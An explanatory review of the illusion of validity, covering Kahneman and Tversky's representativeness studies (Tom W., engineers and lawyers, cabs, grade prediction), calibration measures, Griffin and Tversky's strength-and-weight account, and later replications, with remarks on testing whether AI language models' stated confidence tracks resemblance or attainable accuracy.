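# Confidence that follows resemblance instead of accuracy: the finding in people and how to test for it in AI models

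## What it means for confidence to follow resemblance

The illusion of validity is the unwarranted confidence people have in a prediction because the predicted outcome fits the evidence well. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in the early 1970s, using the example of a librarian, as part of their research on heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities.

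In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described a man called Steve, whose former neighbour calls him shy, withdrawn and helpful, a "meek and tidy soul" with a passion for detail. The problem is to judge how likely Steve is to be a farmer, a salesman, an airline pilot, a librarian or a physician. They reported that in problems like this, people rank the occupations by probability in exactly the same order as by similarity to the description. They called this way of judging the representativeness heuristic. People who use it judge how probable it is that Steve is a librarian by how much he resembles their picture of one.

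Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people's confidence in a prediction depends primarily on how well the predicted outcome matches the evidence, "with little or no regard for the factors that limit predictive accuracy". Someone who reads a description that matches the stereotype of a librarian will therefore be very confident that the person described is a librarian, even if the description is "scanty, unreliable, or outdated". Tversky and Kahneman also observed that psychologists who conduct selection interviews often feel sure of their predictions even though they know the large literature showing how fallible such interviews are.

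The librarian passage is an illustration and cites no experiment. Most of the experiments behind the general claim are in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), which had already used the phrase "illusion of validity". That paper also has a slightly more precise version of the idea, in which confidence reflects how much better the chosen outcome fits than the alternatives do. In that version, a sketch that fits a librarian and an accountant equally well should leave people unsure of both.

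Judging by resemblance can be reasonable, since the outcome that best fits the evidence is often the most likely one. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to judging distance by clarity. Nearer objects usually look sharper, so the rule has some validity, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Their 1973 draft, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, adds that climbers can't stop a sharply outlined hilltop from looking near, but they can learn to allow for clear weather before setting out.

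### What limits accuracy

Several things affect how often a prediction comes true and have no effect on how well it fits the evidence.

People can give too little weight to the amount of evidence when they judge how confident to be. Tversky and Kahneman asked readers to imagine an urn of red and white balls, with two thirds one colour and one third the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Most people feel that the small sample is much stronger evidence for a mainly red urn, because it has a higher proportion of red. If mainly red and mainly white urns were equally likely beforehand, the correct odds in favour of a mainly red urn are 8 to 1 after the small sample and 16 to 1 after the large one.

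A description can also be wrong or out of date. Kahneman and Tversky made both points about a sketch of Tom W., a graduate student. A psychologist had supposedly written it during Tom's last year at school, using projective tests, which infer personality from responses to ambiguous material. Such tests are notoriously poor, so the sketch may never have fit Tom. Even if it did, he may have changed since. Neither possibility affects how much the sketch sounds like a student of a particular subject.

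The base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant population before anything is known about the case, also matters. Suppose there are 20 farmers for every librarian, and a description like Steve's fits 80% of librarians but only 10% of farmers. Among 100 librarians and 2,000 farmers, it fits 80 librarians and 200 farmers. Someone who fits the description therefore has an 80 in 280 chance, or 29%, of being a librarian. "Farmer" is still the better guess, even though the description fits librarians eight times as often.

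Chance also limits how accurate a prediction can be, because nothing known at the time settles the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report on improving expert forecasts, described an editor who reads the manuscript of a novel and says that only one in twenty comparable books impressed him more. His opinion of the book may be sound, but its sales are still highly unpredictable, as he would admit.

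Together, these limits determine attainable accuracy, the highest rate of correct predictions that the available evidence allows. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who calls heads on every toss will be right 70% of the time, and no strategy can do better. Someone who calls heads at random on 70% of tosses and tails on the rest will be right only 58% of the time. For people who fit Steve's description in the example above, attainable accuracy is 71%, reached by saying "farmer" each time.

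### Measuring confidence against results

Confidence here means the probability a person or model assigns to their own prediction being correct. If a reader predicts that Steve is a librarian and thinks there is a four in five chance of being right, their confidence is 80%.

One case cannot show whether a stated probability was a good one. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) pointed out that a single false statement does not discredit a judge who gave it a probability of 70%. But if the judge gave 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turned out true, the judge is poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between a person's confidence and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person gets 80 right out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence.

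Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of correct predictions. A person who averages 80% confidence and gets 70% right is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If the same person got 95% right, their overconfidence would be minus 15 points, meaning they were underconfident.

Neither measure captures discrimination, which is whether someone is more confident when right than when wrong. Discrimination can vary while calibration stays perfect. Suppose two forecasters each get 70 of 100 predictions right. The first states 70% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help separate the right predictions from the wrong ones. The second states 90% for half of the predictions and gets 45 of those 50 right, then states 50% for the other half and gets 25 right. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but does discriminate. Someone who stated 99% and 80%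 for the same two halves would discriminate just as well, but would be overconfident by nearly 20 points on average.

### What a sound predictor does

In statistical theory, as Kahneman and Tversky explained in 1973, a prediction should depend on three things: background information such as base rates, specific evidence about the case, and the expected accuracy of predictions from such evidence. The expected accuracy determines how much weight the other two receive. As it falls, the prediction should move from what the evidence suggests towards the base rate. Predictors may ignore the base rate entirely only if they expect to be infallible.

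In the editor's problem, suppose that novels of this type sell 10,000 copies on average and that a book at the threshold of the top 5% sells 50,000. Predicting 50,000 would match the editor's impression, but it would be right only if impressions predicted sales perfectly. If impressions were unrelated to sales, the best prediction would be 10,000 for every manuscript. With a correlation of 0.25, a simple linear prediction moves a quarter of the way from the average to the matching value, to 20,000. Statisticians call this kind of prediction regressive.

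When the prediction is a category, the adjustment for less reliable evidence is a change in confidence. For example, a file might contain personality sketches of people, half of them librarians and half salesmen, from which a careful reader can name the occupation correctly 90% of the time. If a clerk replaces a random half of the sketches with sketches of other people from the same population, and the reader can't tell which, the reader will be right on 90% of the genuine sketches and 50% of the replacements, so average confidence should drop to 70%. If the clerk replaces them all, it should drop to 50%. In both cases, confidence should drop even though the sketches fit the stereotypes as well as before.

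However, confidence should fall only to the level that the base rate supports. If there are 20 farmers for every librarian, someone who knows nothing else about Steve can reasonably be 95% confident that he is a farmer. Weak evidence should lower confidence only in predictions that depend on it, and this one depends on the base rate instead.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Discussions of the illusion of validity often run together three different claims:

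- People are overconfident on average, so that their mean confidence exceeds the share of predictions they get right.
- Confidence responds to resemblance. The better an outcome fits the evidence, the surer people are of it.
- Confidence fails to respond to attainable accuracy. When evidence becomes thinner, older or less reliable and its fit with the outcome stays the same, confidence falls too little or not at all.

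Average overconfidence is the easiest of these to measure, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found it in most of the tasks they reviewed. They also found that weather forecasters, who typically had several years of experience giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. But average overconfidence reveals little about whether confidence follows resemblance, because it can be zero even in a person whose confidence depends only on resemblance.

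For example, the file of librarians and salesmen might now contain 100 sketches from a reliable source and 100 from an unreliable one. The reader knows which source each sketch came from but ignores this. The reader is 90% confident about a sketch that strongly fits one of the two stereotypes and 60% confident about one that fits weakly.

| Source of sketch | Fit | Predictions | Confidence | Correct |
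|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Strong | 50 | 90% | 50 (100%) |
| Reliable | Weak | 50 | 60% | 35 (70%) |
| Unreliable | Strong | 50 | 90% | 40 (80%) |
| Unreliable | Weak | 50 | 60% | 25 (50%) |
| All | | 200 | 75% on average | 150 (75%) |

Over the whole file, overconfidence is zero and calibration is perfect, since 90 of the 100 predictions held at 90% are correct and 60 of the 100 held at 60%. Yet confidence depends entirely on fit, and it averages 75% for both sources even though accuracy is 85% for the reliable source and 65% for the unreliable one. A tester would therefore find the same reader 10 points overconfident using only the unreliable sketches, or 10 points underconfident using only the reliable ones.

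Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2012), in *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments*, put this pattern in general form. In their model a judge forms an impression, C, of how strongly the case at hand points to some outcome, and converts it into a probability P by the rule

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + βC

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome, a scale on which 50% is zero and near-certainties are far from zero in either direction. To be well calibrated, a judge must change α with the base rate and β with how well the evidence predicts the outcome. A judge who considers only the case at hand keeps both constant, so their probabilities are too high when the outcome is rare and too low when it is common. They are also too extreme when the evidence is poor and too moderate when it is good.

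Confidence can follow resemblance even when people know the setting. Brenner and colleagues had students predict share prices in a simulated market, where 30% of prices rose for some students and 70% for others. Afterwards, the two groups estimated on average that about 30% and 73% of prices had risen. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people adjusted their probabilities only partly for the base rate and not at all for the quality of the evidence.

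In other cases, too, some of these claims are true and others false. A person who works out every probability correctly and then adds five percentage points is overconfident on average, but their confidence still responds to attainable accuracy as it should. A person who answers "75%" to everything ignores both attainable accuracy and resemblance. Confidence that rises with resemblance may be justified, provided that it also falls when the evidence is less trustworthy. The illusion of validity requires both that confidence follows resemblance and that it neglects what limits accuracy, so a test has to vary either resemblance or the limits on accuracy while holding the other fixed.

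The neglect of accuracy seems less complete than the phrase "little or no regard" suggests. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), a draft of the paper they published the following year, Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized that lower expected accuracy would reduce people's confidence but leave their predictions unchanged, and their results supported this. People who were told that such predictions succeed 27% of the time gave an average confidence of 56%, compared with 70% among people who were told 55%. Confidence was therefore 14 points lower for a 28-point difference in expected accuracy, while the rankings of the outcomes came no closer to the base rates.

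The same question arises for AI language models, because they state a percentage when asked how sure they are, and people use it to decide whether to check an answer or act on it. If the percentage follows how well the answer fits the question and takes too little account of how often such answers can be right, it will mislead users most when the evidence fits the answer well but is unreliable.

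## The experiments on people and the designs they offer

Most of the evidence that people predict by resemblance comes from a handful of short questionnaire studies that Kahneman and Tversky published together in 1973. Some studies asked people to predict a category, such as a student's field of study, and others asked them to predict a number, such as a student's grades. Most participants were paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon. Few of the studies measured confidence, and only one compared predictions with real outcomes, so they support some claims about the illusion of validity much better than others.

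### Tom W.'s field of study

Kahneman and Tversky used a personality sketch of Tom W., a graduate student, supposedly based on a psychologist's projective tests. It describes an intelligent but uncreative young man who likes order, makes corny puns, has flashes of science-fiction imagination and shows little sympathy for other people. They asked 65 people to rank nine fields by how similar Tom was to the typical graduate student in each. They asked 114 psychology graduate students at three American universities to rank the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Another 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated the percentage of first-year graduate students in each field.

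| Field | Estimated base rate | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
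| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across the nine fields, judged likelihood correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with estimated base rates. The second correlation is negative because Tom happens to resemble students in some of the smaller fields but not those in the two largest.

More than 95% of the graduate students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the estimates put almost three times as many students in those fields. That ranking would be right if the sketch were more than three times as likely to describe a computer science student as a student of humanities or education. Whether the students made an error therefore depends on how good the evidence was, and Kahneman and Tversky asked them about this afterwards. Their median estimate was that predictions from projective tests would pick the right field 23%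 of the time, compared with 53% for predictions from school leavers' own accounts of their interests and plans.

If the base-rate estimates are correct, someone who ignored the tests and guessed humanities and education for every student would be right 20% of the time. By the graduate students' own estimates, projective tests would improve on that guess by about three percentage points. They still ranked the fields almost exactly as the sketch suggested.

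A follow-up that appears only in the 1972 draft shows how reluctant people were to give up the sketch. Kahneman and Tversky told the same graduate students that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and asked them to explain how his personality fitted this choice. Only 24% mentioned the simplest explanation, that Tom's test results were wrong. The rest, and even most of those who mentioned it, explained his career by something in the sketch, such as his deep moral sense or a supposed need to deal with inferiors.

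### Telling people how often predictions succeed

The comparison of 70% and 56% confidence comes from a second study with the same nine fields. Kahneman and Tversky wrote five short sketches of ninth-grade boys, supposedly by a counsellor who had interviewed each boy once. They told 55 people that students like themselves predicted correctly from such sketches in about 55% of cases, and told 50 others that the figure was about 27%.

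A success rate of 27% is only seven points better than naming the largest field every time, so people who heard it should have moved their rankings much closer to the base rates, but they didn't. The average correlation between a person's rankings and the base rates was .16 in this group and .13 in the other, a difference well within chance.

Confidence changed only half as much as the stated accuracy, so it exceeded the stated success rate by more in the low-accuracy group (29 points) than in the high-accuracy group (15 points). This is consistent with people adjusting for accuracy, but not enough. However, participants may have doubted the stated rate or thought themselves better judges than other students. The rate described how often people succeed, which can be lower than the accuracy the evidence allows if people use the evidence badly. The excess therefore does not directly measure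 overconfidence.

The five sketches also show the danger of relying on one example. Judged likelihood followed similarity for all of them, with correlations from .88 to .96. The correlation between judged likelihood and the base rates ranged from −.35, for a boy who resembled a computer scientist, to .62, for one who resembled a business student. The business student sketch alone could have suggested that people use base rates well, when the boy just happened to fit a common field.

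Participants could use base rates when they had no other useful information. Kahneman and Tversky added a student called Don and said only that he had taken part in the original study and was now in graduate school. The judged likelihoods for Don correlated .74 with the base rates.

### Engineers and lawyers

People in these studies had to supply the base rates themselves and may not have thought of them. Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates in their next problem. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. They could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimates.

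Bayes' rule specifies how much the base rate should matter. In its odds form it is

O = Q × R

Here Q is the prior odds, the number of engineers divided by the number of lawyers. R is the likelihood ratio, how many times more likely a randomly chosen engineer is to have such a description than a randomly chosen lawyer. Their product, O, is the odds that the man described is an engineer.

Suppose a description is four times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer. With 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the odds that it describes an engineer are 30/70 × 4, or 1.71 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the odds are 70/30 × 4, or 9.33 to 1, which is 90%. People's answers for the same description should therefore differ by 27 percentage points between the two groups.

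Nobody knows the likelihood ratio, R, of a description like these, but the experiment works without it. Both groups read the same descriptions, so R cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's, leaving 70/30 divided by 30/70, or 5.44. For any description, the odds that the person is an engineer should therefore be 5.44 times as high in the group with 70 engineers.

The mean estimates were 55% in that group and 50% in the group with 30 engineers. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and for every description the two groups' median answers were closer to being equal than to satisfying Bayes' rule. A small difference would be correct if a description were strong evidence of profession. If R were 50, the right answers would be 99% and 96%. But one description, of a man named Dick, fit an engineer and a lawyer equally well. He was described as 30, married, without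 children, able, motivated, promising and popular with colleagues. R is therefore 1 and the answer should equal the base rate, 70% in the first group and 30% in the second, yet the median answer was 50% in both.

Kahneman and Tversky also asked people about a randomly chosen man without describing him. The median answers were exactly the base rates, 30% and 70%. A worthless description therefore led people to ignore base rates that they used correctly when they had no description.

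This neglect varies with how the problem is presented. Participants in the 1973 study only read that the descriptions had been drawn at random. According to *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023), which reviews later work on the problem, people neglect base rates considerably less when they watch the draw or carry it out themselves. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to give base rates more weight when the rates were extreme or when there was no stereotype to match. For example, people judging whether a student will win a fellowship have no picture of a typical winner, so they may start from the number of fellowships available.

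The 1972 draft also describes a task that produces base-rate neglect without any stereotype. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. Kahneman and Tversky gave 36 people only this information, and their median probability that the cab was Blue was 80%. Another 35 people also read that a witness had identified the cab as Green, and that in tests the witness got the colour right four times out of five. Their median probability for Blue was 20%. The correct answer is 59%, because in 100 such accidents the witness would say "Green" for 17 of the 85 Blue cabs and 12 of the 15 Green ones, so 17 of the 29 cabs identified as Green would be Blue.

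An answer of 20% equals the witness's error rate. These people took full account of the reliability of the evidence but ignored the base rate, whereas the graduate students who judged Tom W. ignored both. People can therefore neglect one without the other, and a test for one kind of neglect does not detect the other.

### Predicting grades

Numerical predictions should vary less when the evidence is weaker. In a simple linear prediction, if the evidence has a correlation of r with the outcome, the predictions should have r times the standard deviation of the outcomes. A person who predicts by resemblance leaves out this adjustment. If a student's description is more impressive than 90% of other students' descriptions, that person predicts that the student's grades will also be higher than those of 90% of other students.

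Kahneman and Tversky tested this by comparing predictions with evaluations of the same evidence. One group read five adjectives that a counsellor had supposedly used to describe each of several college freshmen, and estimated what percentage of the class had descriptions suggesting greater academic ability. Another group predicted each student's class standing at the end of the year. The prediction should stay closer to the middle than the evaluation, because it depends not only on the description but also on whether the counsellor was right and what happened during the year.

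In the adjectives study, the average standard deviation was 25.7 percentile points for evaluations and 24.0 for predictions. With paragraph-long reports, it was 22.2 for evaluations and 21.4 for predictions. Neither difference was statistically significant. With groups of about 37 people, a modest difference could have gone undetected, but not one as large as sound prediction requires. In the adjectives study, the 95% confidence interval implied by the reported test result extends only to a difference of about 4.4 points. Even if the difference were that large, predictions would be 83% as varied as evaluations, which would be appropriate only if a few adjectives from an interview correlated above .8 with a student's grades.

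Ruth Beyth got the same result over a longer interval in a master's thesis at the Hebrew University, which Kahneman and Tversky describe. Statistics students read accounts of single practice lessons by trainee teachers. Some judged the quality of the lesson and others predicted how competent the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were no closer to average than the evaluations, even among people who made both judgments.

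In a further study, three groups predicted the grade point averages of ten students from the same ten percentile scores, but each group believed the scores measured something different. The first group learned that the scores were the students' percentile standing in grades, so it only had to convert one scale to another. The second believed they came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's result could change a great deal with mood and sleep. The third believed they came from a test of sense of humour, which predicted grades only weakly.

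| Meaning of the scores | People | Mean predicted grade | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile in grades | 32 | 2.27 | .91 |
| Mental concentration | 37 | 2.35 | .87 |
| Sense of humour | 35 | 2.46 | .69 |

Predictions from mental concentration were about as varied as straight conversions, despite the warning that the test was unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that concentration seems like a form of academic ability, so a high score resembles high grades even if the score is unreliable. People varied their predictions less when predicting from humour, which doesn't resemble academic ability, but only enough to suit a correlation of about .70. If the true correlation were .3, the standard deviation of their predictions should have been about .27.

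Mean predicted grades also rose as the evidence became less relevant, which Kahneman and Tversky called leniency. People seem to have given students the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was poor.

The one study with real outcomes took place at the officer selection board of the Israeli army. Experienced officers who had tested and observed candidates for several days predicted the final grade each successful candidate would get in officer training. In more than 200 cases, the predicted grades had almost the same distribution as the actual ones, except that the officers predicted too few failures. All of the officers knew of research in which such predictions had a correlation of only .20 to .40 with results. At those correlations, the predictions should have had 20% to 40% of the spread of the actual grades. Kahneman and Tversky did not report how far individual predictions missed,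 or how confident the officers were.

### Regression toward the mean

The officers did not allow for regression toward the mean in their predictions. When two measures correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. If the officers' predictions had a correlation of .3 with final grades, candidates predicted to finish two standard deviations above the mean would on average finish only 0.6 standard deviations above it. The imperfect correlation is enough to produce this effect. Candidates at the top of any ranking tend to have had some luck, and they are unlikely to be as lucky again.

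Training in statistics did not make this obvious. Kahneman and Tversky asked the psychology graduate students about a randomly selected person who had scored 140 on an IQ test. A score is the sum of a true value and a random error, and the students had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. A score so far above the average of 100 probably includes some good luck. If 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences, the best estimate of the true value is 136, and the range should centre on it. Of 108 students, 73 centred their range on 140, 24 centred it lower and 11 centred it higher.

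People who do notice regression often look for a cause. Instructors at a flight school followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed manoeuvre and concluded that praise did harm, because the next attempt was usually worse. The attempt after an exceptionally good or bad manoeuvre is likely to be closer to the pilot's average, whatever the instructor says. When Kahneman and Tversky described the case to the graduate students, none of them gave this explanation. One of their explanations was that praise made the pilots overconfident.

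### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

If confidence follows resemblance, it should rise when the evidence fits an outcome better. Kahneman and Tversky argued that a set of scores fits an outcome better when the scores agree. People are more confident that a student will average a B after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C. The standard linear model of prediction, which adds up the scores with fixed weights, gives no basis for this difference, because its expected error is the same whether or not the scores agree.

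Consistent scores are also more common when tests measure nearly the same thing, and then a second test has little to add. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of r with later grades and a correlation of ρ with each other, with all the variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Since the tests are equally good, the best linear prediction weights them equally, so it depends on their sum. The sum has a covariance of 2r with grades and a variance of 2 + 2ρ. Its squared correlation with grades is therefore 4r² / (2 + 2ρ), or

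R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

Here R is the correlation between the best prediction and the outcome, not the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If each test's correlation with the outcome, r, is .4 and the tests are uncorrelated, R is .57. If the tests have a correlation of .8 with each other, R falls to .42, barely better than the .40 for one test alone.

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told them that the tests in one pair were highly correlated, that those in the other were not, and that all four predicted college performance equally well. One pair was creative thinking and symbolic ability, and the other was mental flexibility and systematic reasoning. Half the participants saw these labels swapped between the pairs, so the test names could not explain the result. People were more confident when using the correlated pair, at every level of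 predicted grades (t = 4.80 with 129 degrees of freedom). The 1972 draft mentions several studies of this kind, all with the same outcome.

This is the clearest experimental evidence in the paper that confidence can move in the opposite direction from attainable accuracy. The paper doesn't give the mean confidence for either pair, so the difference can't be expressed in percentage points. If each person rated both pairs, as the degrees of freedom suggest, the t value corresponds to a moderate average difference of about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual differences.

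Kahneman and Tversky found in many studies, including their own, that people are most confident when they predict outstanding success, less confident when they predict complete failure, and least confident when they predict a mediocre result. Plotted against the predicted level of achievement, confidence is J-shaped. But if predictions are not regressive, their average errors are largest at the extremes. For example, if predictions vary as much as outcomes and have a correlation of .3 with them, a prediction two standard deviations above average is too high by 1.4 standard deviations on average, while predictions of an average result are right on average.

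### Two ways to compare judgments

Almost all of these studies compare one set of human judgments with another, using one of two designs.

In the design Kahneman and Tversky labelled A-XY, people make two judgments, X and Y, from the same evidence, A. One is a prediction. The other is a judgment that uncertainty about the outcome should not affect, such as how similar Tom W. is to a computer scientist or how impressive a freshman's description is. If the two agree closely, resemblance is enough to explain the prediction. Whether close agreement is an error depends on the quality of the evidence, because the two judgments ought to agree when the evidence is perfect.

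In the AB-X design, people make the same judgment, X, with different information, A or B. The engineers and lawyers problem changes the base rate but keeps the same descriptions, and the grades study changes what the scores mean but keeps the same scores. The studies with correlated tests and with stated success rates of 55% and 27% use the same logic, with confidence as the judgment. This design directly tests whether people respond to something that limits accuracy. Its precision depends on how well the experimenter can specify the correct response. For engineers and lawyers, Bayes' rule gives an exact ratio. For the test of mental concentration, the experimenters never stated a correlation with grades, so the theory requires only that predictions vary less than straight conversions.

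People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, whatever the question, so their predictions can look suitably cautious next to real outcomes even if they have not thought about uncertainty. Both designs also deal with this problem, because they compare two judgments on the same scale and the tendency affects both judgments. Neither design requires anyone to know the true outcome, which makes them useful for testing a language model as well as a person.

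### What the studies left unmeasured

Tom W. and the five boys have no true field of study, so nobody could score the predictions about them as right or wrong. These experiments therefore can't show how overconfident people were or how well their confidence distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones. The officers' predictions can't show this either, because they had outcomes but no confidence ratings.

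There is also less direct evidence that confidence follows resemblance than that prediction does. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence about confidence was the effect of consistent inputs and the J-shaped curve. In their study of five boys, they collected similarity rankings and confidence for each sketch but did not report whether people were more confident about the boys who fitted a field more closely. Consistency might also raise confidence for reasons unrelated to resemblance, for example because people wrongly believe that two agreeing tests are independent confirmation.

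Participants had no chance to learn from results, either. Earlier research had mostly used long series of trials with feedback, and it gave a more favourable picture of people's judgment. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that Peterson and Beach's 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory and statistics could serve as the basis for psychological models of human inference. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged the difference in method. They wrote that people who get feedback make predictions that roughly reproduce the pattern of outcomes, giving different answers to the same evidence on different occasions. That is also an error, since the best prediction for given evidence doesn't change from one trial to the next, but it differs from treating each impression as if it were certain to be right.

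### Replications

Researchers have replicated some of the early work on representativeness, but not the 1973 paper as a whole. In a preregistered experiment published in 2024, Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong repeated nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper, *Subjective Probability*, with 623 online participants. Eight of the problems, which test how people judge probabilities, including their tendency to ignore sample size, replicated. The result makes it more plausible that judgment by representativeness is a real and durable effect, but it provides little evidence about confidence in predictions.

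The same group found that the choice of personality sketch can affect the results. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) tested 1,032 people for the conjunction effect, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone because the combination fits a description better. They found support for the effect with a sketch of a woman called Linda, but could not fully reproduce the earlier findings with a sketch of a man called James.

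A replication of all the 1973 studies is under way. *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions* (Chan and Feldman, 2024) sets out the plan as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the methods before the researchers collect any data. *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited* (Rahal, 2024) accepted the plan in principle in May 2024. Chan and Feldman appear not to have published results as of December 2026. The results in their submitted manuscript are placeholders generated from random data to show what the final paper would look like.

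The plan is for about 800 Americans to complete all the studies online. Naseem Dillman-Hasso, a reviewer whose comments Rahal published, objected that people might learn from one problem how to answer the next. He also pointed out that participants on the recruitment platform have a lot of practice. In one of his own samples, the median person had completed 1,719 studies. In their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, Chan and Feldman answered that dozens of their group's earlier replications had used the same arrangement without clear order effects, and that they would test for such effects. Another reviewer, Peter White, suggested analysing each person's first study separately as a simple check.

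The reply also lists weaknesses in the original work. Most of the 1973 materials are lost, and the groups that judged Tom W. were not formed at random. The similarity ratings came from Oregon volunteers, and the likelihood judgments came from psychology graduate students. Random assignment in the new study should show whether this difference between the groups affected the close match between the two sets of rankings.

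Chan and Feldman decided not to tell participants that 55% or 27% of predictions succeed, because they considered the deception unnecessary and unconvincing. They will instead ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, and they class this part of their project as a conceptual replication. The new data should show whether correlated tests still raise confidence, but not whether confidence still falls by only half as much as the accuracy people are led to expect.

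## Why it happens, and what can imitate it

Psychologists have several explanations for why people base their confidence on how well the evidence fits a conclusion and give too little weight to what limits accuracy. Critics argue that some of the overconfidence in these studies comes from the choice of questions or from random error in people's answers. Experiments that change the evidence or the questions can partly tell these accounts apart, because the accounts imply different results.

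### Strength and weight

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published the best-known explanation in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how much of it there is or how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the credibility of the writer is weight. They proposed that people react mainly to strength and adjust too little for weight. If so, people should be overconfident when striking evidence has little weight, and underconfident when a large body of evidence points only slightly one way.

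*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force, includes an early manuscript of the paper with an experiment about spinning coins. A spun coin, unlike a tossed one, tends to favour one side because of slight imperfections in its rim. Sixteen Stanford students imagined a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw 12 samples of 3 to 33 spins, each with more heads than tails, and stated how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers would win $20.

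Bayes' rule gives the correct answers. The coin is equally likely to favour either side beforehand. Each head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the coin favours heads, and each tail is 1.5 times as likely if it favours tails. After h heads and t tails, the odds that the coin favours heads are therefore

odds = 1.5ʰ / 1.5ᵗ = 1.5ʰ⁻ᵗ

Only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both have a surplus of five, so both give odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The students' median confidence was 92.5% for the small sample and 60% for the large one.

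| Heads and tails | Spins | Correct probability | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | 77% | 66.9% |
| 10 and 7 | 17 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 17 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 33 | 88% | 60% |

With n for the number of spins, the same rule in logarithms separates weight from strength:

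ln(odds) = n × (h − t)/n × ln 1.5

Here n is the weight and (h − t)/n is the strength, and doubling either should double the log-odds. Tversky and Griffin fitted the students' median answers with a formula that raises strength and weight to separate powers, both of which should be 1. The best-fitting powers were 1.0 for strength and 0.17 for weight. With a power of 0.17, doubling the number of spins at the same proportion of heads raises the log-odds by only about an eighth.

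The students were at most 8 points overconfident but up to 28 points underconfident. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people undervalue large samples than that they overvalue small ones.

Base rates also had too little influence. Tversky and Griffin gave 40 students coins with a known chance of favouring heads (the base rate), which ranged from 10% to 90%. After seven heads in ten spins, the students' median confidence that the coin favoured heads was 60% when the base rate was 10% (the correct answer was 36%) and 85% when it was 90% (the correct answer was 98%). Their confidence rose with the base rate, but by less than half as much as it should have.

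Accuracy also depends on how variable the outcome is, and people seem to find this especially hard to take into account. In a study by Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett that the manuscript describes, people judged how well one pupil's lead over another in spelling tests would predict a later lead. Most (69%) realised that 20 tests are a better basis for prediction than one, but only 19% realised that the result of 20 later tests is easier to predict than the result of one.

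Outside games of chance, researchers usually can't measure the strength and weight of evidence separately, so the theory is harder to test. Griffin and Tversky suggested that people have weightier evidence about themselves than about strangers. In one experiment, students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted both their own and the stranger's choices in a game of cooperation and competition. Their confidence averaged 84% for themselves and 83% for the stranger, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% about the stranger. This fits the theory, although nobody measured the weight of the evidence independently.

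### Looking for supporting reasons

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people look for reasons to support the answer they have chosen and neglect reasons against it. If so, asking them for a supporting reason should change nothing, but asking for a contradicting reason should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

Koriat and colleagues tested this with 200 volunteers who answered two-choice general-knowledge questions. As predicted, writing down a supporting reason had no effect on calibration, and writing down a contradicting reason improved it, though only modestly. People who wrote one reason of each kind did not improve reliably. Some people struggled to argue against their own answers, and the researchers had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

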